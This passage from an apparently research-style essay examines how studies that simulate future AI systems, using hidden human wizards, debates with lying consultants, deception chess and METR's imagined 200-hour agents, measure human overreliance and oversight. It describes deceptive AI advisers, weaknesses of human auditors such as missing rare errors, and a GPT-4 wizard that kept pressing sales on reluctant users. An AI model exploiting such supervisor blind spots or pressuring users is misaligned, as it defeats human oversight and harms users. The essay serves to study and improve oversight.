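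Another reader objected that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers, in which case the loss isn't evidence about deception. Confusion belongs in an experiment on whether people can use expert advice under realistic conditions, but it makes it harder to measure how much harm the liars did. A few games with the same player, opponent and clock but only honest advisers would have separated the effect of confusion from the effect of deception.

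### Protocols that AI systems cannot run yet

AISI still recommends experiments in which people stand in for AI systems. Its agenda calls for researchers to test new supervision methods as others propose them, using human participants where language models cannot yet carry them out.

One candidate for testing with people is prover-estimator debate, which was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. One side breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The method has been analyzed mathematically, but according to AISI nobody has tested it in practice. Tests with people could show whether the instructions are workable and where participants get stuck, but they would be less useful for showing that the method resists a very capable liar.

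AISI also asks whether experiments with humans can reproduce the benefit of cross-examination, a technique Michael and colleagues did not use. AI systems may be better participants in these experiments, even if they argue less well than a university debating team, because software can be restored exactly to an earlier state. Carro and colleagues' use of Claude shows that ordinary debates no longer need human stand-ins the way they did in 2019.

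Another part of the agenda concerns people who audit the work of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. AISI expects these auditors to find it hard to stay alert for the rare harmful case, because almost everything they see will be harmless. The judges and chess players did not have this problem, because they knew that somebody might well be lying to them.

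## Researchers who pretended to have 200-hour AI agents

In early 2026, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent two hours pretending to have AI agents much stronger than any that existed. They wrote down what they would ask the agents to do and what results they would probably get. Nobody played the AI, whereas in the debates and chess games people had supplied its arguments and advice.

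Their colleague Thomas Kwa ran the exercise. He expected that by late 2027 METR might need effective AI help just to keep up with new models, and he wanted to learn how people would work with such agents before METR depended on them.

### The rules of the game

The imagined agents had a time horizon of about 200 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an agent should complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A 200-hour task is about five weeks of full-time work for a person, although an agent might finish it much faster.

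Kwa set these conditions:

- Only METR had the new agents. Everyone else had the technology of February 2026, when the best agents had a time horizon of about 12 hours.
- On tasks as clear-cut as METR's usual tests, the agents succeeded 50% of the time if the task would take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time if it would take 40.
- On tasks with results that were harder to check, the game master decided how well the agents did.
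- The agents wrote as well as an entry-level METR employee, provided they had the relevant context.
- They worked twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of the time, and METR could afford to run them.

One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, and Kwa was the game master. Each 15-minute turn represented half a day, with five minutes for a team meeting and ten for about five hours of work. The players entered their own actions and their agents' actions in a shared spreadsheet. They completed four turns, or two simulated days, so only 40 minutes of the session represented work, and the rest went to planning, meetings and discussion.

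The game master ruled on each task by estimating how long it would have taken METR's staff. In an earlier version, he scored each task for messiness and drew the result at random, but this was too slow for three players who each took 16 or more actions. Instead, the players made a quick guess and checked it with him.

Even these agents would need supervision on ordinary tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates by task length, and on such a curve the two success rates imply that the agents would complete about 94% of eight-hour tasks. Someone would still have to find the roughly one in 17 that went wrong.

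### Where the time went

Most of those present estimated that the agents made them three to five times as productive as the tools of February 2026, or enough to do one to two weeks of work in two days. They had little time to develop ideas, because an agent could build a first version of an idea as soon as someone thought of it. The players expected to spend all their time understanding the results when a task was easy for the agents, and all of it checking when the task was near the limit of what the agents could do.

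One player, Nate Rush, spent the first day directing agents to improve METR's systems for collecting data from people. On the second day, he was fully occupied with understanding what the other two players' agents had built.

The nights were hard to use well. An agent might do 200 hours' worth of human work before morning, but only on a suitable task, such as improving a well-defined score. The players would have to arrange their projects to have such a task ready each evening. They could also try their three best ideas at once instead of choosing one, but they would then have more to keep track of.

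Another player, Tom Cunningham, imagined writing down his goals, letting an agent draft a report, giving feedback and repeating. He quickly ran into delays in starting new experiments and getting comments from other people. He suggested that agents could predict colleagues' comments and survey results, so he could improve a report before asking anyone to read it. This would probably save reviewers from making obvious points, but an agent is least likely to predict objections that nobody on the project has thought of.

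Cunningham compared his role to that of a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a research lab. He thought many principal investigators don't have time to understand detailed statistical or conceptual arguments, so their junior researchers have little incentive to check them, and the lab can end up producing superficial papers. He worried less about this with agents because "you can always have cheap verification".

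That seems too optimistic. Cunningham wanted a second agent to audit each claim in a report and mark it with a tick or a cross. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display with ticks, and it did not reduce overreliance. An independent audit might work better, but a busy lab head would struggle to judge whether the second agent could find errors that the first one missed.

Kwa also sketched how a future METR project might go, from the first idea to a published paper on whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. The table groups his steps by what takes up the time.

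| Type of work | Time |
|---|---|
| Agents building the test, analysing results and revising the paper | About 8 hours |
| A researcher designing the test, examining results and writing with an agent | 6 days |
| Running experiments, collecting human data and waiting for access to a model | 12 days |
| Approval and review by METR's leaders and an AI company | 24 days |

The project would take 42 days, about 126 times as long as the agents' share of the work, counting nights and weekends. Infinitely fast agents would save one working day. Review would take more than half of the total, including 14 days for a company's review before publication.

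The rules may exaggerate this delay, because under them only METR had the new agents. If reviewers had them too, they could work faster, but they would probably also have more papers to review.

### The speed-up rule

Kwa expressed the lower estimate, a threefold speed-up, as a rule of thumb:

speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

The imagined agents had about 17 times the time horizon of the real ones, and 17 to the power 0.39 is 3.02, which matches the estimated threefold speed-up. This match doesn't test the rule, because the exponent comes from that estimate (log 3 / log 17 = 0.39). An estimate of a fivefold speed-up would have given an exponent of 0.57. A single estimate also can't show whether speed-up follows a power law.

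The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. If the true value were 5.3 hours, a threefold speed-up would imply an exponent of 0.30, so doubling the time horizon would make people 23% faster. At 66 hours, the exponent would be 0.99, and doubling the time horizon would make people almost twice as fast.

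Equal multiples of a time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was more regular for longer tasks, so this is mainly a reason not to apply the rule to much weaker systems.

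The game's short length may matter more than any of this, because a company's 14-day review can't delay anyone in a game that lasts two simulated days. The threefold figure therefore reflects how much the players thought they could do before the long waits began, and the speedup for finished papers would probably be smaller. Kwa warned against emphasising the number because the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done.

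### Output that nobody saw

This was an extreme form of open role-play, in which the AI's work existed only as entries in a spreadsheet. Nobody could overrely on the AI, because it produced no real work that they could accept by mistake. Players also knew at once when the game master ruled that an agent had failed. Real supervisors get no such ruling, and the programmers who missed silent defects mostly felt sure of their code.

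The exercise could not measure overreliance, but not because participants knew that people were playing the AI. Michael and colleagues' judges knew this too, but they read real arguments and could be fooled by them.

The METR players did no checking either, so they had to guess how long it would take. The estimated speed-up depends heavily on that guess. Suppose a task takes 40 hours with the tools of early 2026. If a researcher with the new agents spends two hours giving instructions and eight checking the result, the speed-up is fourfold, but it drops to twofold if checking takes 18 hours.

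The players couldn't learn where their agents were weak, either. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who worked with that agent for a month might learn which tasks to check closely, but might also learn to trust it on tasks where it later failed.

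Still, the exercise was an easy way to find out where supervisors would run short of time, since it took four people two hours and needed no special software. Rush's trouble keeping up on the second day is believable even if the imagined output was too good, because three people who each direct several fast agents can easily produce more than they can read, and errors in the output would add to the work.

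A later version could test supervision directly. At the start of the second day, the game master could hand each player a real report containing planted errors and give them ten minutes to decide whether to use it. The errors might not resemble those a 200-hour agent would make, but the game would at least test whether players notice them.

### Real agents at the end of 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when leading models had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. That figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa expected 200-hour agents within 12 to 18 months of the game. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, so the time horizon would have to double about every three to four and a half months.

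Progress has been fast enough to make that plausible. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a working week means 40 hours, 200-hour agents would arrive about eight months later, in mid-2027. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours.

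These figures are less exact than they look. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and its new set includes much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human completion times could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the estimated arrival of 200-hour agents about four months earlier or later.

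The larger uncertainty is how well the agents do on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies the tasks that the company's own researchers give to agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This suggests a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most on such work, far less than a working week.

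The gap looks even wider at 80% success. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by Naam (2026) imply an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes on real tasks inside OpenAI, while the imagined agents had one of 40 hours on clear-cut tasks. This measure is very sensitive to bad tasks, since no agent can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible. But even if the real time horizon were much longer than 12 minutes, supervisors would have more failures to find than the METR players had to imagine.

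Agents also remain weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, part of METR's own job. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". For now, people would have to supply the ideas, as the researcher does in the imagined sabotage project.

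People do work with real agents much as they did in the game. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September 2026, OpenAI describes researchers who often run several agent sessions at once, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A nonprofit may find the spending harder to copy. Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, an expense the game's rules left out.

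Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relay METR's finding that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's speed estimate concerns how quickly a company's models improve, whereas the players estimated how much of their own work they could finish. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

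METR could test the speed-up rule on its own staff. If agents' time horizon has grown from 12 hours to 40, the rule predicts that staff now work about 1.6 times as fast as in February.

Kwa hoped to run the game about once a month with different teams, but METR does not appear to have published a later run. He proposed one version with 50-hour agents to help METR plan its next quarter, and noted that it would have to happen before real agents caught up. Real agents have now nearly reached that level, at least on clear-cut tasks. METR's staff could play that version, do the same work with real agents, and compare how long they expected checking the work to take with how long it took.

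## Where the cases agree, where they differ, and what threatens their validity

The table lists the main cases from the preceding sections. The last column matters because researchers can count overreliance only if they know which outputs were wrong.

| Case | What stood in for the AI | Did participants know? | What the researchers measured | Right answers known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening typewriter, 1983 | A typist | Accounts differ | Writing speed, opinions | Not applicable |
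| Data-analysis assistant | A researcher with prepared suggestions | No | Suggestions adopted, comments | No |
| Web agent | A researcher with a mouse and keyboard | No | Interview answers | Yes |
| Sepsis adviser | Nothing: the model was real | Yes | Treatment choices, think-aloud remarks | No |
| Emergency robot | A hidden operator | No | Which way people went | Only in the dark-room test |
| Drone adviser | Software that disagreed at random | No | Answers reversed | Yes |
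| Mammogram ratings | Ratings chosen by the researchers | No | Ratings the radiologists gave | Yes |
| Diagnostic advice | GPT-4o's advice with planted errors | No | Diagnostic scores | Yes |
| Debate and consultancy | Students and researchers | Yes | Verdicts, confidence | Yes |
| Deception chess | Three stronger players | Yes | The result, guesses about who lied | Yes, from computer analysis |
| 200-hour agents | Nobody: players imagined the output | Yes | Estimated speed-up | No output to judge |

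When researchers could count the errors people accepted, they usually found many. The cases also show that people's opinions of a system are a poor guide to how well they use it. Retired executives rated a very slow dictation system as better than writing, and people who set their own permission rules felt in control while approving most of the excessive requests.

The rates at which people accepted errors vary too much to average. Lying consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, while the least experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for about 80% of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

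Studies of real systems vary just as widely. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams with AI partners gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to be corrected. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted 61% of a model's wrong suggestions and 77% of its right ones on a set of low-confidence questions. But the 1.7% figure counts only people who started out right, whereas many participants in the second study probably didn't know the answer, since those who rejected a wrong suggestion were still right only 28.9% of the time.

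Overreliance has no single "true" rate to check a simulation against, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular feature of the simulation makes the rate higher or lower than it would be with the system it represents.

### What a person can still play

A hidden person is limited to human knowledge and cannot work as fast as software. CSIRO's *Wizard of oz*, a short guide to the method, gives the operator's knowledge and background as the method's main drawback. This limit affects the typewriter, the data-analysis assistant, the web agent and the debates.

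Because a hidden human is limited to human abilities, these studies probably underestimate overreliance on systems much stronger than people. An assistant that works at human speed gives its user time to check, and other people can usually recognise a person's mistakes. The studies can overestimate overreliance when the planned system is weaker than a person, as it was in 1983. The hidden human then understands vague requests better than the machine would, and people may accept advice because it suits them unusually well.

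One remedy is to give the wizard a stronger program to consult. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 people played Connect 4 alongside a robot, against a computer opponent. A hidden operator spoke through the robot, but the advice came from a program that can work out the best move from any position. In one round the robot suggested second-best moves, which even an experienced player can rarely tell from the best ones. The researchers could therefore plant errors too subtle for the participant or the wizard to see.

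This only works where software already outperforms people, and in those cases the researchers could often connect the software directly, so the wizard mainly adds conversation. A wizard also can't explain a move that no person understands. Nasir's robot sometimes justified a move by giving its probability of winning, which the participant had no way to check.

In parts of mathematics, AI is already too capable for a hidden person to simulate. No one could have written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as fast as Claude did. But people probably still have an advantage in some open-ended work. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

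An expert could therefore still play a future system that does this kind of work well, for instance by writing a research report with one serious flaw for a supervisor to find. Speed need not be an obstacle, because researchers can store work that took skilled people two weeks to produce and release it in two minutes. But answers to follow-up questions would still come at human speed. The range of suitable tasks will also shrink as models improve.

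Readers also need to know how good the wizard was. Independent experts could grade the wizard's output and publish the error rate, which few of the robot experiments in Riek's review reported.

### Errors of the wrong kind

The mistakes people make, or invent for a machine, differ from a machine's own mistakes, which affects every case with planted errors. Measured overreliance is too low when the errors are obvious and too high when they were chosen because they are tempting. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, for example, the faulty answers were the ones most people reach on their own.

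AI systems also fail at tasks people find easy, which an experimenter may not think to imitate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether such failures reduce use more than failures on hard tasks. They had 577 people use an AI system to produce diagrams, and made it fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of either the easier or the harder diagrams. People used the system less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is mildly reassuring for experimenters who plant errors of the wrong difficulty, though the study measured willingness to use a system, not the ability to notice its mistakes.

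The best remedy is to collect errors from real systems, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did. For a system that doesn't exist yet, researchers can plant several kinds of error and report the results for each. If people catch 80% of one kind and 10% of another, a designer would learn very little from the 45% average.

### Errors that come too often

Experiments also make errors far more common than they would be in a good system. The drone adviser disagreed with participants half the time at random, consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and three of the six diagnostic cases contained planted errors. Suppose a future system makes one error in 200 decisions. The chance that a session of 40 decisions contains at least one error is

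1 − (199/200)⁴⁰ = 18%

More than four out of five participants would see no errors. The researchers would need about 20,000 decisions, or 500 sessions, to observe 100 errors. Even then, if people accepted half of the errors, the margin of error on that acceptance rate would be about ten percentage points.

| Error rate | Chance of any error in 40 decisions | Decisions needed for 100 errors | Sessions of 40 |
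|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 200 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 50 | 55% | 5,000 | 125 |
| 1 in 200 | 18% | 20,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 100,000 | 2,500 |

The difficulty of checking the machine itself can grow even faster. *The Verification Tax* (2026) analyses how many examples an auditor needs to show that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the auditor wants a margin of error proportional to the model's error rate, the number of examples grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that rate. When the error rate halves, the auditor therefore needs about four times as many examples, whereas the number of decisions in the table only doubles.

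Researchers plant errors to avoid these problems, but people search differently when there is often something to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and expertise made no clear difference. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. These explanations suggest different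 remedies. A shorter shift may help someone whose mind wanders, but someone too willing to answer "nothing there" may need a reason to be more suspicious.

Adding more supervisors may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking a majority vote made the miss rate worse. If each person independently finds a target with probability *p*, then

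P(at least two of three find it) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.489, the vote is right about 48.4% of the time, slightly less often than one person alone. A vote improves accuracy only when the average voter is right more than half the time.

These results suggest that planting many errors makes studies underestimate overreliance. Research on automation suggests the same. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

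One explanation, from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), is that checking takes time, so people who expect fewer errors should check less. In the paper's mathematical model, a better AI system may not reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 tasks and its user misses 20% of them, so two get through. If the system improves to five errors but the user checks less and misses 40%, two still get through. The paper tested some of its predictions on AI reviewers, but people may not adjust their checking as the model predicts.

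The size of the effect for AI oversight is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from searching for objects in images, which is very different from reviewing a contract or a program. Caruso and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured large effects, and few of the studies they reviewed made targets rarer than one in 100. The effect was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and supervisors of AI systems seldom get such feedback.

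False statements about accuracy can push the result in the opposite direction. In *The AI behind the curtain*, Collins (2026) criticises a study in which researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, then showed them predictions that were right only 58.3% of the time. Participants who followed the model too often had good reason to, given what the researchers had told them, so high overreliance in such a study partly reflects the false accuracy claim. The first ten ratings in Dratsch and colleagues' study, which were correct, may have had a similar effect.

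A smaller design would give each participant 40 decisions, with a single planted error near the end. A hundred participants would encounter 100 errors in 4,000 decisions, each after seeing only correct work. One error in 40 is still five times as common as one in 200, so the researchers could run a second group with more errors to see how much frequency matters.

Employers might also plant errors to keep supervisors alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. Students found more of these rare targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained the letter and told them afterwards where it was. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones,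 so planting arithmetic mistakes might not help a reviewer notice a missing assumption. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

Epping and colleagues tried a different remedy on a website where people label medical images. People missed fewer rare cells when half of the feedback images contained one, even though only 20% of the other images did. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer also helped. A company could train its reviewers this way without adding errors to their real work.

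### The effect of the label "AI"

In most of the hidden-wizard and scripted cases, participants thought advice came from a machine. Their belief may itself change what they do.

In *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), 48 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness. Half chatted with "COCCO", supposedly a chatbot, and half with "Hugo", supposedly a researcher. An experimenter played both from the same script. On half the questions, the script called for the assistant to challenge the participant's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and let them change it.

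| | Changed their answer for the "chatbot" | Changed their answer for the "human" |
|---|---|---|
| All challenged answers | 63.7% | 31% |
| Challenged with a hint they had not asked for | 72.6% | 47% |
| Challenged with no hint | 50% | 12.8% |

The difference is large, but the label may not explain all of it. COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about 12. Hugo also had a smiling photograph and more varied wording. People may take "are you sure?" as a test of their resolve when a researcher asks it, but as a sign that they made a mistake when a chatbot does.

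Amiot and colleagues considered whether people had followed COCCO because they thought the experiment required it. They rejected this explanation because the people who followed the assistant most thought it had hurt their scores. This reason seems weak to me, since people who follow advice they think is bad may well be trying to please the experimenter. The assistant challenged both right and wrong answers, so the percentages measure compliance, not overreliance.

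Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that when money was at stake, merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it against their own assessment and the information in front of them, often at a cost to themselves and others. But in the medical experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by similar amounts whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The AI label therefore seems to matter in some settings and not others.

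If people defer more to machines than to other people, studies that tell participants a human is playing the AI will underestimate overreliance. Michael and colleagues' judges knew they were talking to people and might have believed an AI consultant more readily. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same recorded advice at the same reply speed, labeled as human for one group and as AI for the other.

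The description of an AI system also affects what people think of it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues hired five customer-support workers to play a travel-booking bot. The researchers told participants that the bot was modelled on, for example, a "toddler" or a "trained professional travel assistant". The workers did not know which description a participant had read. People who had read a description suggesting low competence were more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 out of 5) than people who had read one suggesting high competence (3.42), apparently because they had expected less and were pleasantly surprised. Introducing a simulated future system as extremely capable may therefore lower people's opinion of good but imperfect advice.

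### Participants who suspect a person

A participant who realizes that a human is behind the simulation no longer responds as they would to an AI system. If people follow machines more than they follow other people, suspicion that researchers fail to detect makes measured overreliance too low.

Khadpe and colleagues asked participants at the end how they thought the system worked technically, without hinting that a person might be involved. They excluded 13 people who suspected that one was, leaving 140. Most of the 13 had noticed a typing error or a slow reply. Excluding them keeps their suspicion from affecting the results but may bias the sample, since people who notice small oddities may also be better at noticing an AI system's errors. Researchers should report results both with and without these participants.

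In *Vero*, Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) took elaborate steps to prevent suspicion. Their wizards joined group video calls behind a moving cartoon figure and spoke in their own voices. Participants first watched a film that described the AI teammate as "highly classified" and as having several accents, and that included a demonstration of Google software making a phone call. Afterwards, about 92% of the 168 participants said their teammate was a technology. The researchers asked directly whether it was a technology or a human, so some participants may not have considered that it could be a person until they read the question.

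Telling participants about the wizard doesn't determine what they believe either. Nasir's robot told some people that a human was controlling it, told others that it was autonomous, and told the rest neither.

| What the robot told participants | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a person controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a fully autonomous machine" | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| "I am being controlled by a human" | 3 | 3 | 5 |
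| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only three of the 11 people who heard the truth believed it. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how often they followed it over the whole session. Nasir and colleagues suggest that some studies may not need to hide the wizard, but with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference. In the Dundee dictation experiment, people who knew about the operator rated the system higher.

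Any study with a hidden wizard should ask participants whether they believed the system was an AI. If the answers are evenly split, researchers can compare the two groups to see whether belief made a difference.

### The ethics and cost of deception

Deception may be harmless in a study of holiday bookings, but it is harder to justify when people confide in what they think is a machine, as in the study of simulated conversations with dead relatives. A debriefing tells them that a stranger read their messages but can't restore their privacy. Researchers can at least let them withdraw their data then.

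Deception can also make people feel manipulated. In Amiot and colleagues' experiment, a third of participants remarked that the assistant might be trying to mislead them. Their suspicion was correct, since the assistant had challenged their answers whether or not those answers were right.

Collins explains that experimental economists effectively ban lying to participants, partly because it affects other people's research. Many researchers recruit from the same websites, where some workers complete studies all day. Someone who has read several debriefings about fake AI systems may doubt the next AI system they see, even if it is real. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants who suspected deception were less likely to go along with the group. Similar suspicion about AI would make measured overreliance too low in later studies. Collins raises this concern but does not measure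 how much suspicion has changed results.

Researchers often defend simulating AI because they need to control its errors. Collins thinks language models have weakened the case for simulation, because they make it easy to build a working system for almost any task, though he accepts that researchers who use a working system lose some control. They can avoid this loss by recording real outputs and selecting which ones to show, provided participants learn that the selection isn't typical. For systems beyond current models, researchers can use open role-play, which involves no deception, and Michael and colleagues' judges took it seriously enough to be fooled.

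When a study needs deception, researchers could ask participants beforehand to consent to reading some things that may be untrue. This respects their choice but may make them all more suspicious. Recruiting people who have never taken part in such a study, or asking participants how many they have done, would help show whether earlier deception has affected the results.

### Short sessions and low stakes

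Gu's analysts worked for about 75 minutes, and METR's players simulated only two days. Habits of supervision may take months to form. Sessions this short probably show less overreliance on a reliable system than longer use would, because people have not yet grown used to finding nothing wrong. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people cannot sustain attention effectively over hours of monitoring. It adds that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure and trust the system too much.

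Experience can also improve supervision. Someone who uses an AI system every day may learn which tasks it gets wrong, but a newcomer has no chance to. In that case, a short session would overestimate overreliance. Even the direction of the bias depends on whether the system makes enough visible errors for users to learn from.

The effect of low stakes is easier to interpret. Amiot's participants received a five-euro gift card however well they did, and choosing the wrong drone target harmed no one. People with little to lose have less reason to check, so measured overreliance is too high. Paying for correct answers, as Shaw and Nave did in one experiment, partly fixes this. But participants also know that researchers are watching them, which may make them more careful than they would be alone at work.

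A long study inside an organisation would address both problems. Suppose 20 employees each review 20 pieces of AI work a day for 50 working days. That is 20,000 decisions, enough for 100 errors at a rate of one in 200. With the employees' consent, researchers could plant those errors and compare the first two weeks with the last two. They would have to remove any missed errors before they did harm. With only about 20 errors in each two-week period, researchers would detect only a large change in habits.

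### Language models as wizards

A language model can reply faster than a person, doesn't get tired, and can follow the same instructions in hundreds of sessions. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2013), in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, concluded that human wizards need more support to behave consistently. Vrins, Pruss and colleagues (2024), in *Wizard-of-Oz vs. GPT-4*, propose that a model can replace the human wizard in conversational tasks such as brainstorming.

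Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, tested GPT-4 as the wizard in a study of how people would respond to a future chatbot that encourages them to buy electric cars. They first ran 131 conversations between the wizard and a participant also simulated by GPT-4, and checked the messages for insults, repetition and confusing language. Then 56 real people chatted with the wizard, which called itself Jamie and did not say whether it was a bot.

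People rated the conversations at about 4.4 out of 5, but many realised that Jamie was a bot because it typed faster than a person could. In most oversight studies this would help, because participants are supposed to believe they are using a machine.

The model's faults are a bigger problem. Jamie kept selling after people clearly said they were reluctant. It never suggested a compromise such as leasing a car, and sometimes wrongly assumed that people could charge a car at home or afford one. In one of the earlier conversations between two models, the wizard and the simulated participant swapped roles. A person who rejects Jamie's advice may be reacting to GPT-4's pushiness, which a future system might not have. Because of crude faults like these, measured overreliance is lower than it would be with a better system.

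The rehearsal with simulated participants only roughly predicted how the conversations with people would go. The wizard repeated itself more with another model than with people, and reviewers saw the pushiness and false assumptions more clearly in the conversations with people. Researchers can use a rehearsal to catch offensive messages with little effort, but they still need to run a pilot with people.

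Even a model can reply differently each time it gets the same instructions, so two participants may not see the same error. Hidden instructions like Shaw and Nave's can at least control which answer the model presents. Researchers could also save one set of replies and show it to everyone, but then the model couldn't respond to questions.

Hosted models can change or disappear, which makes a study hard to repeat. *SRWToolkit* (Nilgar, Van Laerhoven and Kinoti, 2025) describes software that runs simulated robot characters with language models on the researcher's own computer. If the researchers keep the model files and settings, another team could later use the same wizard. Nilgar and colleagues tested the software with only 11 people, and their small models would be poor stand-ins for a very capable system.

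For simulating future systems, combining a person and a model looks more promising than using either alone. Having a person edit a model's drafts, as the wizard in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* did, improves individual messages but slows the replies. Researchers could instead have experts prepare a strong piece of work with a known flaw, then let a model present it and answer questions at machine speed. The model could defend the flaw when a participant challenged it, which a fixed script cannot do. The researchers would have to check that the model did not reveal the flaw or introduce new ones, and its defence would be only as persuasive as current models allow.
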